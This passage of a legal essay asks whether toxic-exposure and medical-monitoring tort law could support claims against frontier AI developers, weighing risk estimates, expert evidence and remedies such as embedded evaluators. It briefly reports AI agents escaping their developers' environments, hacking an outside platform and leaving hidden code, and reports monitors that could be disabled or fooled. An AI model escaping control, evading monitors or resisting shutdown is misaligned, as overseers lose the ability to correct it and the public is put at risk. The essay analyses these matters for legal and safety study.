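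Stan reports that the Florida motion also cites an Axios article on tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because without knowing how many incidents involved real damage, a court could not tell whether they were thousands of near misses or thousands of cases of agents ignoring a minor instruction.

On loss of control, the 2026 escapes show that an AI agent can leave the environment its developer built for it, and that the developer may not notice for days. They do not show that an AI system could resist being shut down for long, or that it would pursue a goal that required killing people. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 2026 that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of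 progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The filing deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because securities law punishes false statements to investors. But companies also list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from shareholders' suits, and the prediction concerns future models, to which no plaintiff can yet have been exposed.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A plaintiff could introduce the statement at trial, since a party's own words are generally admissible against it. It would help show that the company knew of the danger, which bears on negligence, but it would be much weaker proof that the danger is real. A tobacco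 executive who admitted in 1960 that cigarettes cause cancer would have been relying on evidence from sick smokers and laboratory studies, whereas the three AI executives were describing what they thought future systems might do.

### Which catastrophes come closest

Of the catastrophes that frontier AI might cause, a cyberattack that kills dozens of people or does a billion dollars of damage comes closest to a known hazard. It is also the only one for which a plaintiff could plausibly show both a known hazard and contact with it, if an AI agent had entered a hospital's or power company's systems and left code behind. The people who depend on those systems would be identifiable, the intrusion would already have happened, and investigators could show what the code was able to do. No court has applied the exposure requirement to such facts, and in most states the plaintiffs would still lose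 because they had no present injury.

If frontier AI contributed to a million deaths, the direct cause would most likely be a pathogen. The pathogen would be a known hazard, but the AI model's contribution is disputed, and nobody is exposed to the pathogen until someone releases it. New tests could settle the dispute about the model, but the plaintiffs still would not have been exposed.

Extinction cannot become a known hazard by experience, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Theory can sometimes establish a hazard without experience. Physicists were confident that a nuclear chain reaction was possible before anyone had produced one, because they agreed on the physics and could measure the relevant quantities. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a more capable system will behave, and they disagree about whether it would be dangerous at all. A court that requires a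 proven hazard would therefore reject claims over extinction risk, even though those plaintiffs could not sue afterward, while it might hear claims from patients of a hacked hospital, who could also sue after being harmed.

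## Whether the increase in risk is significant and can be measured

A plaintiff who met the exposure requirement would still have to show that the developer had significantly increased her risk. Courts in toxic exposure cases do not always require plaintiffs to quantify the increase, but what a plaintiff can recover without doing so depends on which claim she brings.

### Jackson Township's wells

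In 1972 Jackson Township, New Jersey, opened a landfill under a state permit that excluded liquid industrial waste. The township did not monitor the liquid waste people dumped there, and chemicals seeped into the aquifer that fed the neighbours' wells. In November 1978 the local health board told residents to stop drinking the water, which some had drunk for up to six years. For nearly two years they relied on water from tank trucks and then from barrels. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided the claims of 339 of these residents, none of whom sought damages for an existing illness.

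The jury had awarded about $15.9 million, including $8,204,500 for yearly medical examinations, or roughly $24,200 a person. The residents' toxicologist, Joseph Highland, testified that the wells contained 12 chemicals, four of them known carcinogens, and that the residents' risk of cancer had risen. He could not say by how much, because nobody knew how the chemicals acted in combination. An intermediate appeals court threw out the award for examinations, reasoning that the increase in risk might be "so microscopically small as to be meaningless".

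The high court restored it. Justice Gary Stein wrote that doctors may properly act on a serious risk that they cannot quantify. He said courts should weigh how much contact the plaintiffs had with the chemicals, how toxic those chemicals are, how serious the diseases are, how much the plaintiffs' chance of disease has risen compared with other people's, and how much early diagnosis would help. He thought yearly examinations might be justified even if the residents' chance of cancer was only slightly above the national average.

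The same evidence was not enough for the residents' other claim, which sought damages for the increased risk itself. Stein thought juries could not set damages for diseases that might never occur without expert evidence of how likely they were. He admitted that this could be unfair, because a resident who fell ill years later might be unable to prove that the landfill was the cause. He also left open whether someone could recover by proving that the disease was reasonably probable. Two years later, in *Mauro v. Raymark*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey applied that standard to a man who had worked with asbestos. His expert could testify that his risk of cancer was higher, but not that he would probably get it, so he recovered nothing for the risk.

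"Reasonably probable" in these cases means more likely than not. Stein cited several courts that had applied the same standard to enhanced-risk claims, including a federal appeals court that required proof that exposure "more probably than not will lead to cancer". Another court, in a case about polluted wells in Woburn, Massachusetts, explained that a lower threshold would be unfair because paying everyone for a small chance of cancer gives too little to those who get it and a windfall to those who do not.

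A plaintiff who brought an enhanced-risk claim over frontier AI would therefore need evidence that she will probably die in an AI catastrophe. A few researchers would testify to that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But most published estimates are far below 50 percent, so the only realistic claim is one modelled on medical monitoring.

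Stein's factors would help such a claim, because a grave disease can make up for a low probability. He relied on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), which concerned an iron ore plant that was discharging waste into the air and Lake Superior. The federal appeals court could not say that harm was more likely than not, but it held that the risk justified making the company abate the hazard on reasonable terms. That remedy is closer to an order against an AI company than the examinations in New Jersey were, though governments brought the case, not private plaintiffs.

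New Jersey has since restricted these claims. Schwartz and Appel report that in 2008 the state's high court rejected claims for medical monitoring from people who had taken the painkiller Vioxx, because the need for tests is not a harm under the state's product liability statute. If a New Jersey judge classed an AI model as a product, the plaintiff might lose for the same reason.

### How small is too small

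The Reporters of the draft Restatement rule also declined to set a figure. In their 2023 comments, they treat a doubling or tripling of risk as insignificant if the harm remains very unlikely, but they place a rise in cancer risk from 0.8 to 2 percent well above the threshold. The rule that members of the American Law Institute approved in 2024 keeps the phrase "significantly increased risk" without a number.

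The comment about doubling looks odd beside the cases about people who are already ill. When the *Daubert* case, about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness, returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges wanted evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. If a drug doubles the rate of a defect, half the cases among users are due to it, so the drug is the likelier cause of any one case only if it more than doubles the rate. But if a healthy plaintiff's risk of a disease that strikes 1 person in 10 million doubles, she still has only a 1 in 5 million chance of getting it, and no doctor would order tests for that.

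The Reporters' illustration is a rough benchmark for AI, although no court has used it this way. The chemical added 1.2 percentage points to one person's chance of cancer. If a particular model had a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction, it would add 0.0001 percentage points to each person's chance of dying, or 1/12,000 of the chemical's increase. If the whole industry had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction within a decade, it would add 10 points, about eight times the chemical's increase.

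A judge could find the second figure significant without deciding the exact threshold. The first would almost certainly be too small, even though a 1 in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Medical monitoring law does not count expected deaths across the population, because each plaintiff proves only the risk to herself. A class action would not change this, since it would combine many claims without increasing the risk to any one claimant.

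This way of counting also has the strange result that a danger with fewer expected deaths can count for more than one with many. Suppose an AI agent has hidden code in the networks of several hospitals, where 500 patients depend on ventilators. There is a 1 in 50 chance that the code will run before anyone finds it, and half the patients would then die. Each patient's risk has risen by one percentage point, close to the Reporters' illustration, and the expected number of deaths is five. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people has 100 expected deaths, but it adds only 1 in 80 million to any one person's risk. Only the patients could satisfy the significance requirement.

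Safety regulators avoid this result by using two tests. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. But its guidance also treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it exceeds about 1 in 5,000 a year. A court that applied only the first test in a tort case would ignore how many people could die at once, which is why people worry about catastrophes.

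### A lake above Huaraz

A German court recently had to decide whether a measured risk of disaster was large enough to support a claim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake that has grown as the glaciers have melted. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German electricity company, for a share of the cost of flood protection. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts RWE's contribution to industrial greenhouse gas emissions at 0.38 percent by the time of judgment, and the amount he sought at roughly €17,000.

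The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed his claim on 28 May 2025. It accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable under German property law for climate damage abroad, even if its power plants were operating legally. But after visiting Huaraz, court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1 percent. The judges wrote that this figure "rules out any serious concern of an imminent violation of rights". According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*, even if a flood had reached the house, the water would have been only a few centimetres deep and too slow to damage the structure.

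Lliuya's side had proposed multiplying the risk by two to four, because a warming climate will make the mountainsides less stable. The judges answered that their experts had already allowed for warming, and that even the multiplied figure would be below 5 percent and too low. An AI plaintiff might similarly argue that today's small risk will grow as models become more capable. She could multiply a figure that described current models, but not an estimate for the next decade, because forecasters have usually counted the expected progress already.

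A 1 percent chance was too low in Hamm, while a rise of 1.2 percentage points is well above the threshold in the Reporters' illustration. The difference comes mainly from the rules' purposes. The German provision protects owners against an imminent interference with their property, and the court took 30 years as the longest period it could consider. A monitoring claim depends on whether a sensible doctor would order a test, which can be sensible at probabilities too low to justify building a dam. The severity of the harm also matters, since cancer is much worse than minor flooding. For an AI plaintiff, the judgment is a warning about relying on small probabilities, but it is weaker authority against a claim over a 1 percent risk of death.

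### Rivals who would carry on

C2LI (2025), a litigation brief on the case, records that Lliuya lost on the facts because the danger to his property was too small. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether RWE's emissions contributed to the melting above Huaraz. But they rejected RWE's argument that its share of emissions was too small to count, holding that a court should compare a polluter's share with those of other polluters, not with the total. By that comparison RWE was a major contributor, since one study ranked it 42nd among the world's large emitters.

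An AI developer could hardly use the argument that failed for RWE, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If five developers were equally responsible for a 10-point risk, each would account for two points, which is more than the chemical in the Reporters' illustration added. But AI risk is harder to divide than emissions. A court can count tonnes of carbon dioxide because each warms the planet by about the same amount, and AI has no comparable unit. A company's share of users is a poor measure of its share of the danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that nobody outside the company has used.

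American courts have divided liability among companies without knowing which one caused each plaintiff's injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took. The makers had all sold essentially the same drug, so market share was a fair measure of how much harm each had done. It would be a less fair measure for frontier AI companies, because their models differ in capability and safeguards, and a catastrophe might come from the one company that was careless.

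Each developer would also say that the risk would be much the same without it, because its rivals would carry on. If one of the five stopped work and the total fell only from 10 points to 9.8, its contribution by this measure would be 0.2 points. Courts do not usually accept this kind of excuse for harm already done. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, whoever negligently started either fire is liable. But in that case both fires were already burning, while a judge assessing a future risk would have to predict what four other companies will do, and could reasonably treat their work as part of the background.

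The developer might go further and argue that it reduces the danger. Anthropic has long defended building frontier models partly on the ground that powerful AI is coming anyway and that safety-focused companies should be among those at the frontier. If that is right, its net contribution to the risk is negative. Nobody can test the claim by rerunning the last few years without the company, but the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so a judge who was unsure would have to rule against her.

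The fault requirement reduces the figure again. In *Ayers*, a careful township would have kept the chemicals out of the wells, so the township's carelessness caused the whole increase in risk. A careful AI developer would still create some risk. If a company accounts for two points and the precaution it skipped would have removed a fifth of them, its negligence added 0.4 points, a third of the rise in the illustration. To claim the higher figure, a plaintiff would have to persuade the court that developing the model at all was wrongful.

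### How people arrive at a number

All these sums start from an assumed probability, and the published ones come from several methods that give very different results.

The most direct way to measure the risk is to ask someone who works on it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent. He judged current models to be low-risk. A plaintiff would want to quote his estimate to a jury, and the company would want to quote his view of current models. Taken together, the two statements place most of the danger in systems that do not exist yet.

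Companies' reports on their own models mostly avoid probabilities. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or safety research in ways that lead to a catastrophe later, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Such a report resembles a safety case, the structured argument that operators of nuclear plants and railways write to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a safety case template for AI, which argues from test results that a model is not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. Such an argument can support a judgment that a risk is acceptable, but "very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, and the Reporters' comment treats those very differently.

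Researchers have tried to estimate how much AI increases the risk from biological weapons. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median expert's estimate was 1.5 percent if AI models matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and 0.4 percent if synthetic DNA orders were also screened and the models had stronger safeguards. Most of the experts had expected models to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but one model had done so by the spring of 2025.

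The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is a 1.2-point increase in the yearly chance of the epidemic, not in any one person's chance of dying from it. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill 1 in 80,000 of the world's population, so the average person's yearly risk rises by 0.000015 points. The survey comes closer than any other estimate to what a monitoring claim requires, because it compares the risk with and without the AI capability. It would be very good evidence for a regulator, but it is nearly useless to an individual plaintiff because the increase in one person's risk is so small.

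*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray et al., 2025) estimates the expected damage from cyberattacks that use AI. It splits attacks into stages, estimates how much an AI model helps at each stage, partly from the model's scores on hacking tests, and combines the results through simulations. A lawyer can question each assumption separately, which nobody can do with one person's estimate of the probability of extinction. The method works because insurers and security companies have records of thousands of ordinary attacks.

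Estimates of the risk of extinction come mainly from forecasting tournaments and surveys. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament where 169 people debated the main threats to humanity for months. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. In a smaller project published in 2024, the institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, hardly closer than at the start.

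In late 2023, Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was 16 percent. Some researchers answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people failing to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so at least some of the answers depended on the wording.

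| Who made the estimate | Event | Estimate | Added risk to one person, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% | More than 10 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no fixed date | 5% | At most 5 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 3 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.38 |
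| Biosecurity experts, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.3% rising to 1.5% | About 0.000015 |
| Illustration in the draft Restatement, 2023 | Cancer from a chemical | 0.8% rising to 2% | 1.2 |

The first four rows cover all AI development, not one company. The estimates from Hubinger and the AI specialists are above the illustration and those from the superforecasters are below it, so a court would have to decide whose judgment to trust before it could say whether the risk is significant.

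### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They distinguish three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An engineer can sometimes calculate a failure rate from a theory of how the parts behave, but there is no such theory of advanced AI. The third way is subjective judgment, and they think that putting a number on it makes it look more precise than it is.

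A forecaster's record does not solve the problem, because it consists mostly of events that are neither very rare nor very likely. Suppose someone rates 100 unrelated disasters at 1 percent each when the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. Probably none will happen, but there would be a 37 percent chance of that even if the 1 percent estimates were right. It would take hundreds of such forecasts to reveal a hundredfold error, and nobody has made hundreds of comparable forecasts about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason.

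In an essay from earlier that year, the writer Scott Alexander defended putting numbers on one-off events. He argued that a probability is a compact way of saying how confident someone is, and that good forecasters do measurably better than others on one-off questions such as elections. A listener may take "unlikely" to mean 1 percent or 30 percent, whereas a number at least shows how much the speaker and listener disagree. A policymaker who refuses to use any number still has to choose what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small.

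The reply is persuasive about clarity, but it does not show that the numbers are accurate. The best evidence on accuracy comes from the 2022 tournament, whose participants also made predictions for the next few years, which the Forecasting Research Institute checked in 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance that an AI system would reach gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the AI experts had put it at 8.6 percent. It happened that July. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to doubt that the lower estimates of extinction are the more careful ones. But the institute found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risk, so the check does not support the higher estimates either.

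Expert opinion does not settle how large the risk is. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as resources and protection from being shut down. That argument is central to the case for extinction risk, so a low estimate from someone who has never heard it is weak evidence that the risk is low. But the people who know the arguments best often chose their field because they were already worried.

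Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about legislation, and how much its argument would matter in court depends on the type of claim. It would be nearly decisive against an enhanced-risk claim, which requires a probability to multiply by the loss, and it is a serious problem for Weil's punitive damages for the same reason. It is less damaging to a monitoring claim, since the residents of Jackson Township got their examinations even though Highland had no number for the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks, and an inexpensive inspection could be one of them.

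### What a judge would let a jury hear

A federal jury could hear any of these estimates only if the judge admitted them under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has expressly required the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

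In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. An estimate of the chance of extinction does badly on most of these criteria. No one can test it in time, its error rate is unknown, and specialists disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so. A judge would probably exclude testimony that the risk is 10 percent if the witness explained the figure as her overall impression after years in the field.

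The survey by Grace and colleagues would give the judge a count of many experts' answers instead of one person's guess, and it would be reliable evidence of what AI researchers believe. But the plaintiff would be offering it to prove that the belief is true, and the company's lawyer would point out that the narrower question got the higher answer.

The plaintiff would do better with experts who testify about what they have measured. A security researcher could describe code that an agent left in a hospital's network and show what the code does on a copy of the system. A virologist could report how much a model helped volunteers with a laboratory task. Courts routinely admit such testimony, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Supreme Court accepted that experts may rely on experience if they are as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. *Ayers* suggests that such evidence might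 be enough without an overall probability.

But the plaintiff would still have to answer the objection from New Jersey's intermediate court that an unmeasured increase might be trivially small. Highland could point to the exposure levels at which experiments had shown harm, and the state's high court thought the jury could reasonably have inferred from his testimony that the risk was medically significant, though nobody had quantified it. An expert could do something similar for a cyberattack through planted code. But plausible estimates of the risk of extinction range from far below the Reporters' illustration to far above it, and Rule 702 would probably exclude an expert's judgment about which to choose.

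A jury might hear Hubinger's 10 percent estimate even if the judge had refused to let an outside expert give the same figure. The rule that lets a plaintiff use a company's own words against it also covers what employees say about matters within the scope of their jobs, and Hubinger's estimate concerns the subject Anthropic pays him to study. The committee that drafted the rule noted that such statements are exempt from the usual restrictions on opinion evidence. Anthropic would argue that he was speaking for himself. It could also ask the judge to exclude the statement because its power to alarm the jury far outweighs its value as evidence, and a judge who had just excluded the outside expert might well agree.

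State courts have their own rules on expert evidence. Courts in Pennsylvania, where *Redland* is the governing case, ask whether specialists in the field generally accept the expert's method. Tests of a model for dangerous abilities could meet that standard, since developers and government institutes use broadly similar ones. A direct estimate of the chance of extinction would be less likely to meet it, because specialists dispute whether such estimates measure anything.

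### What insurers' exclusions show

A plaintiff might cite insurers' decisions as evidence of the risk, because insurers estimate rare losses and lose money when they are wrong. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already drafted a broader AI exclusion for several of its products. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks anyway, so these exclusions may be weak evidence of catastrophe risk from AI in particular. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, but the point about policies is not controversial.

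An insurance exclusion is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. American home insurance has excluded nuclear accidents for decades, though nobody has shown that an accident at a US commercial reactor killed a member of the public. Insurers exclude risks that they cannot estimate or that would hit all their customers at once, and such risks can be very unlikely to occur. The new AI exclusions are also aimed largely at everyday claims, such as defamation or copyright infringement by a chatbot. If anything, the exclusions help the company in the dispute over Rule 702, because they suggest that insurers, who price risk professionally, do not think they can price this one.

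An insurance premium would be better evidence of the risk than an answer to a survey, because the insurer would have staked money on it. If an insurer charged $10 million a year for $1 billion of cover against an AI cyberattack, it would presumably believe that the yearly chance of paying out in full was below 1 percent, since the premium also has to pay for its costs and profit. The premium might still misstate the risk, because the insurer might have added a large margin for uncertainty or charged too little to win customers. Trout reports that critics of insurance as a form of regulation have documented such underpricing in other industries. Insurers could price only losses that they could pay, which rules out extinction.

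## Whether a monitoring or preventive remedy exists

A plaintiff who proved exposure and a significant increase in risk would still have to identify a useful remedy for the court to order. In a medical monitoring claim, that remedy is a medical test. Both *Redland* and the draft Restatement rule require that the test detect the harm early enough to help, go beyond the care doctors recommend to everyone, and be reasonably necessary under accepted medical practice.

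### Heart scans after fen-phen

Millions of Americans took the diet-drug combination fen-phen before its makers withdrew the riskier ingredients in 1997 because those drugs could make heart valves leak. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can find a leak before the patient feels breathless, and doctors can watch it, treat it or repair the valve. Healthy adults do not routinely have the scan, so it goes beyond ordinary care.

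The debatable element was whether accepted practice called for a scan. In November 1997 the US health department advised all former users to have a physical examination, but advised a scan mainly for those with signs of heart or lung disease. A former user with no such signs would have needed an expert to testify that the department was too cautious in recommending scans. The manufacturer later paid, under a nationwide settlement, for scans for people who had taken the drugs for more than two months.

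A court may deny a monitoring remedy even when a good test exists. Schwartz and Appel report that in 2002 Kentucky's high court refused a supervised fund for fen-phen users who feared a lung disease, because they had no present injury.

The scan works because the damage begins in the patient's own heart. An AI catastrophe would not begin in the victim's body, so a doctor who examined a woman the day before an engineered pandemic would find nothing wrong with her. Early warning would also do her little good. With a week's notice of an attack on the power grid she could store food and water, but no warning would let her escape extinction. Any useful measure would have to protect many people at once, and four candidates already exist in some form: surveillance for new pathogens, defensive cybersecurity, incident reporting, and independent assessors inside AI companies. No court has tested any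 of them against these requirements.

### Sampling sewage for new pathogens

Between February and June 2022, British health officials repeatedly found poliovirus in sewage from north and east London. They offered a booster vaccine to every London child aged one to nine, and no one reported a case of paralysis. In New York State that summer, officials learned of the virus only after it had paralysed a young man. They then found it in sewage that laboratories had collected weeks earlier and kept for other tests.

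The London case is close to the best case for early detection, but laboratories knew what they were looking for and had a vaccine. To find a previously unseen engineered pathogen, they would have to sequence much of the genetic material in a sample and look for anything suspicious. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also evaluates Anthropic's models, has been piloting this. A warning would give people time to isolate the sick and start on a vaccine, though perhaps not much, so the draft Restatement's requirement that treatment be possible and beneficial would be harder to satisfy than *Redland*'s requirement of early detection.

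The larger difficulty is showing that the monitoring goes beyond ordinary care. Natural epidemics already give every government a reason to sample sewage, and the US federal programme cost about $125 million a year in 2025. An AI company could argue, as the railway did about Michael Buckley's cancer screening, that people need this monitoring whatever the defendant does.

Plaintiffs could answer by asking only for the extra surveillance that AI makes necessary. In the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic was five times higher with more capable AI models, so on those figures AI would account for four-fifths of the higher risk. That is a rough basis for dividing the cost of guarding against human-caused epidemics, but not natural ones.

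### Searching a hacked network

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to code that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. The code would have given its author a way into a vast number of servers. It had reached only test versions of the main Linux systems, and their maintainers removed it within days.

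Finding and removing hidden code both detects the problem and fixes it, which makes this the closest AI equivalent of a heart scan. Suppose an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network. Antivirus software and backups are ordinary care that every hospital needs, but a forensic search for whatever the agent left behind goes beyond ordinary care, because a hospital has no reason to pay for one until somebody breaks in. Such a search is also accepted practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard guidance on computer security incidents advises organisations to find and remove an intruder's tools before restoring their systems.

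The cost is modest. In IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations, detecting and investigating a breach cost about $1.5 million on average. Freund's discovery depended on luck, and even a thorough search can miss well-hidden code. But a court would not require a search to be certain to find it, just as it does not require certainty of a mammogram.

The remedy fits the hospital, which has a claim like Jones's, better than it fits the patients. The patients would need their own claim only if the hospital refused to search, and then they would probably sue the hospital too.

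### Reporting near misses

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses. It has received more than two million reports, and its analysts warn regulators and airlines about recurring hazards. Aviation has become much safer over the same period, but for so many reasons that nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

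A similar incident-reporting system for AI would cost little, and a plaintiff could find experts in other industries to call it accepted practice. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had hacked an outside platform. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, so a court that ordered them to do so would be ordering what the law requires anyway, much as if it made a polluter pay for a test that every patient already gets.

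### Assessors inside AI companies

If the danger is in the company's systems, the most direct test is an independent inspection. Two companies began to allow this in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to its systems similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can, however, require the team to leave out certain sensitive information.

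METR's first results are the best evidence of what such assessors can find. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concerned the danger that AI systems will take over AI research. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's securities filing later that month relied on future models, so it did not concede this point about the July models.

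An earlier review, METR (2026), concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, given other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Because the reviewers faulted only the reasoning, their review does not show whether they would have caught a real danger.

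OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The terms differ:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining oversight.
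- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- Transluce has a six-week pilot, unpaid. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve its staff, decides on any further access, and can ask for cuts to the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

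NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That is a good reason to put assessors inside companies during development, though Apollo sells its services as an evaluator and stands to benefit from that conclusion. Inside assessors would matter less if companies could rely on their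 own monitoring, but at the end of 2026 that monitoring is useful but not dependable. A researcher in the AI's place could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors "with modest effort", according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

Detection also has to lead to treatment. A patient whose scan reveals a leaking valve will usually agree to have it repaired. An assessor who finds a dangerous model can tell the company and, within limits, the public, but Transluce's published terms do not include any power to halt training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

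In medical monitoring, the plaintiff also consents to the examination of her own body and sees all the results, whereas here the defendant owns what is examined and can withhold some of the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. A court could limit such redactions with a protective order that lets the plaintiff's experts read what the public cannot, as courts do with trade secrets in patent cases.

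The companies' voluntary arrangements make it harder for plaintiffs to show that the monitoring they want goes beyond ordinary care. Anthropic and others have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If every leading developer already admits assessors, a company can argue that such assessment is ordinary care. The plaintiffs could reply that a six-week pilot on the company's terms is no substitute for permanent inspection. This seems right, since the *Redland* test compares the particular programme the plaintiffs want with the one they would get anyway.

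**Accepted practice.** This requirement is the hardest to meet. In *Redland* the judges could compare the proposed tests with the American Cancer Society's guidelines, but OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Apollo's principles borrow from auditing in other high-stakes industries. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its pilot, but it covers only evaluators' working conditions. A court would also need to know which models an assessor should examine, how often, with which tests, and what result should make a company stop. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access. The Michigan Supreme Court thought courts were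 unfit to write such rules from scratch.

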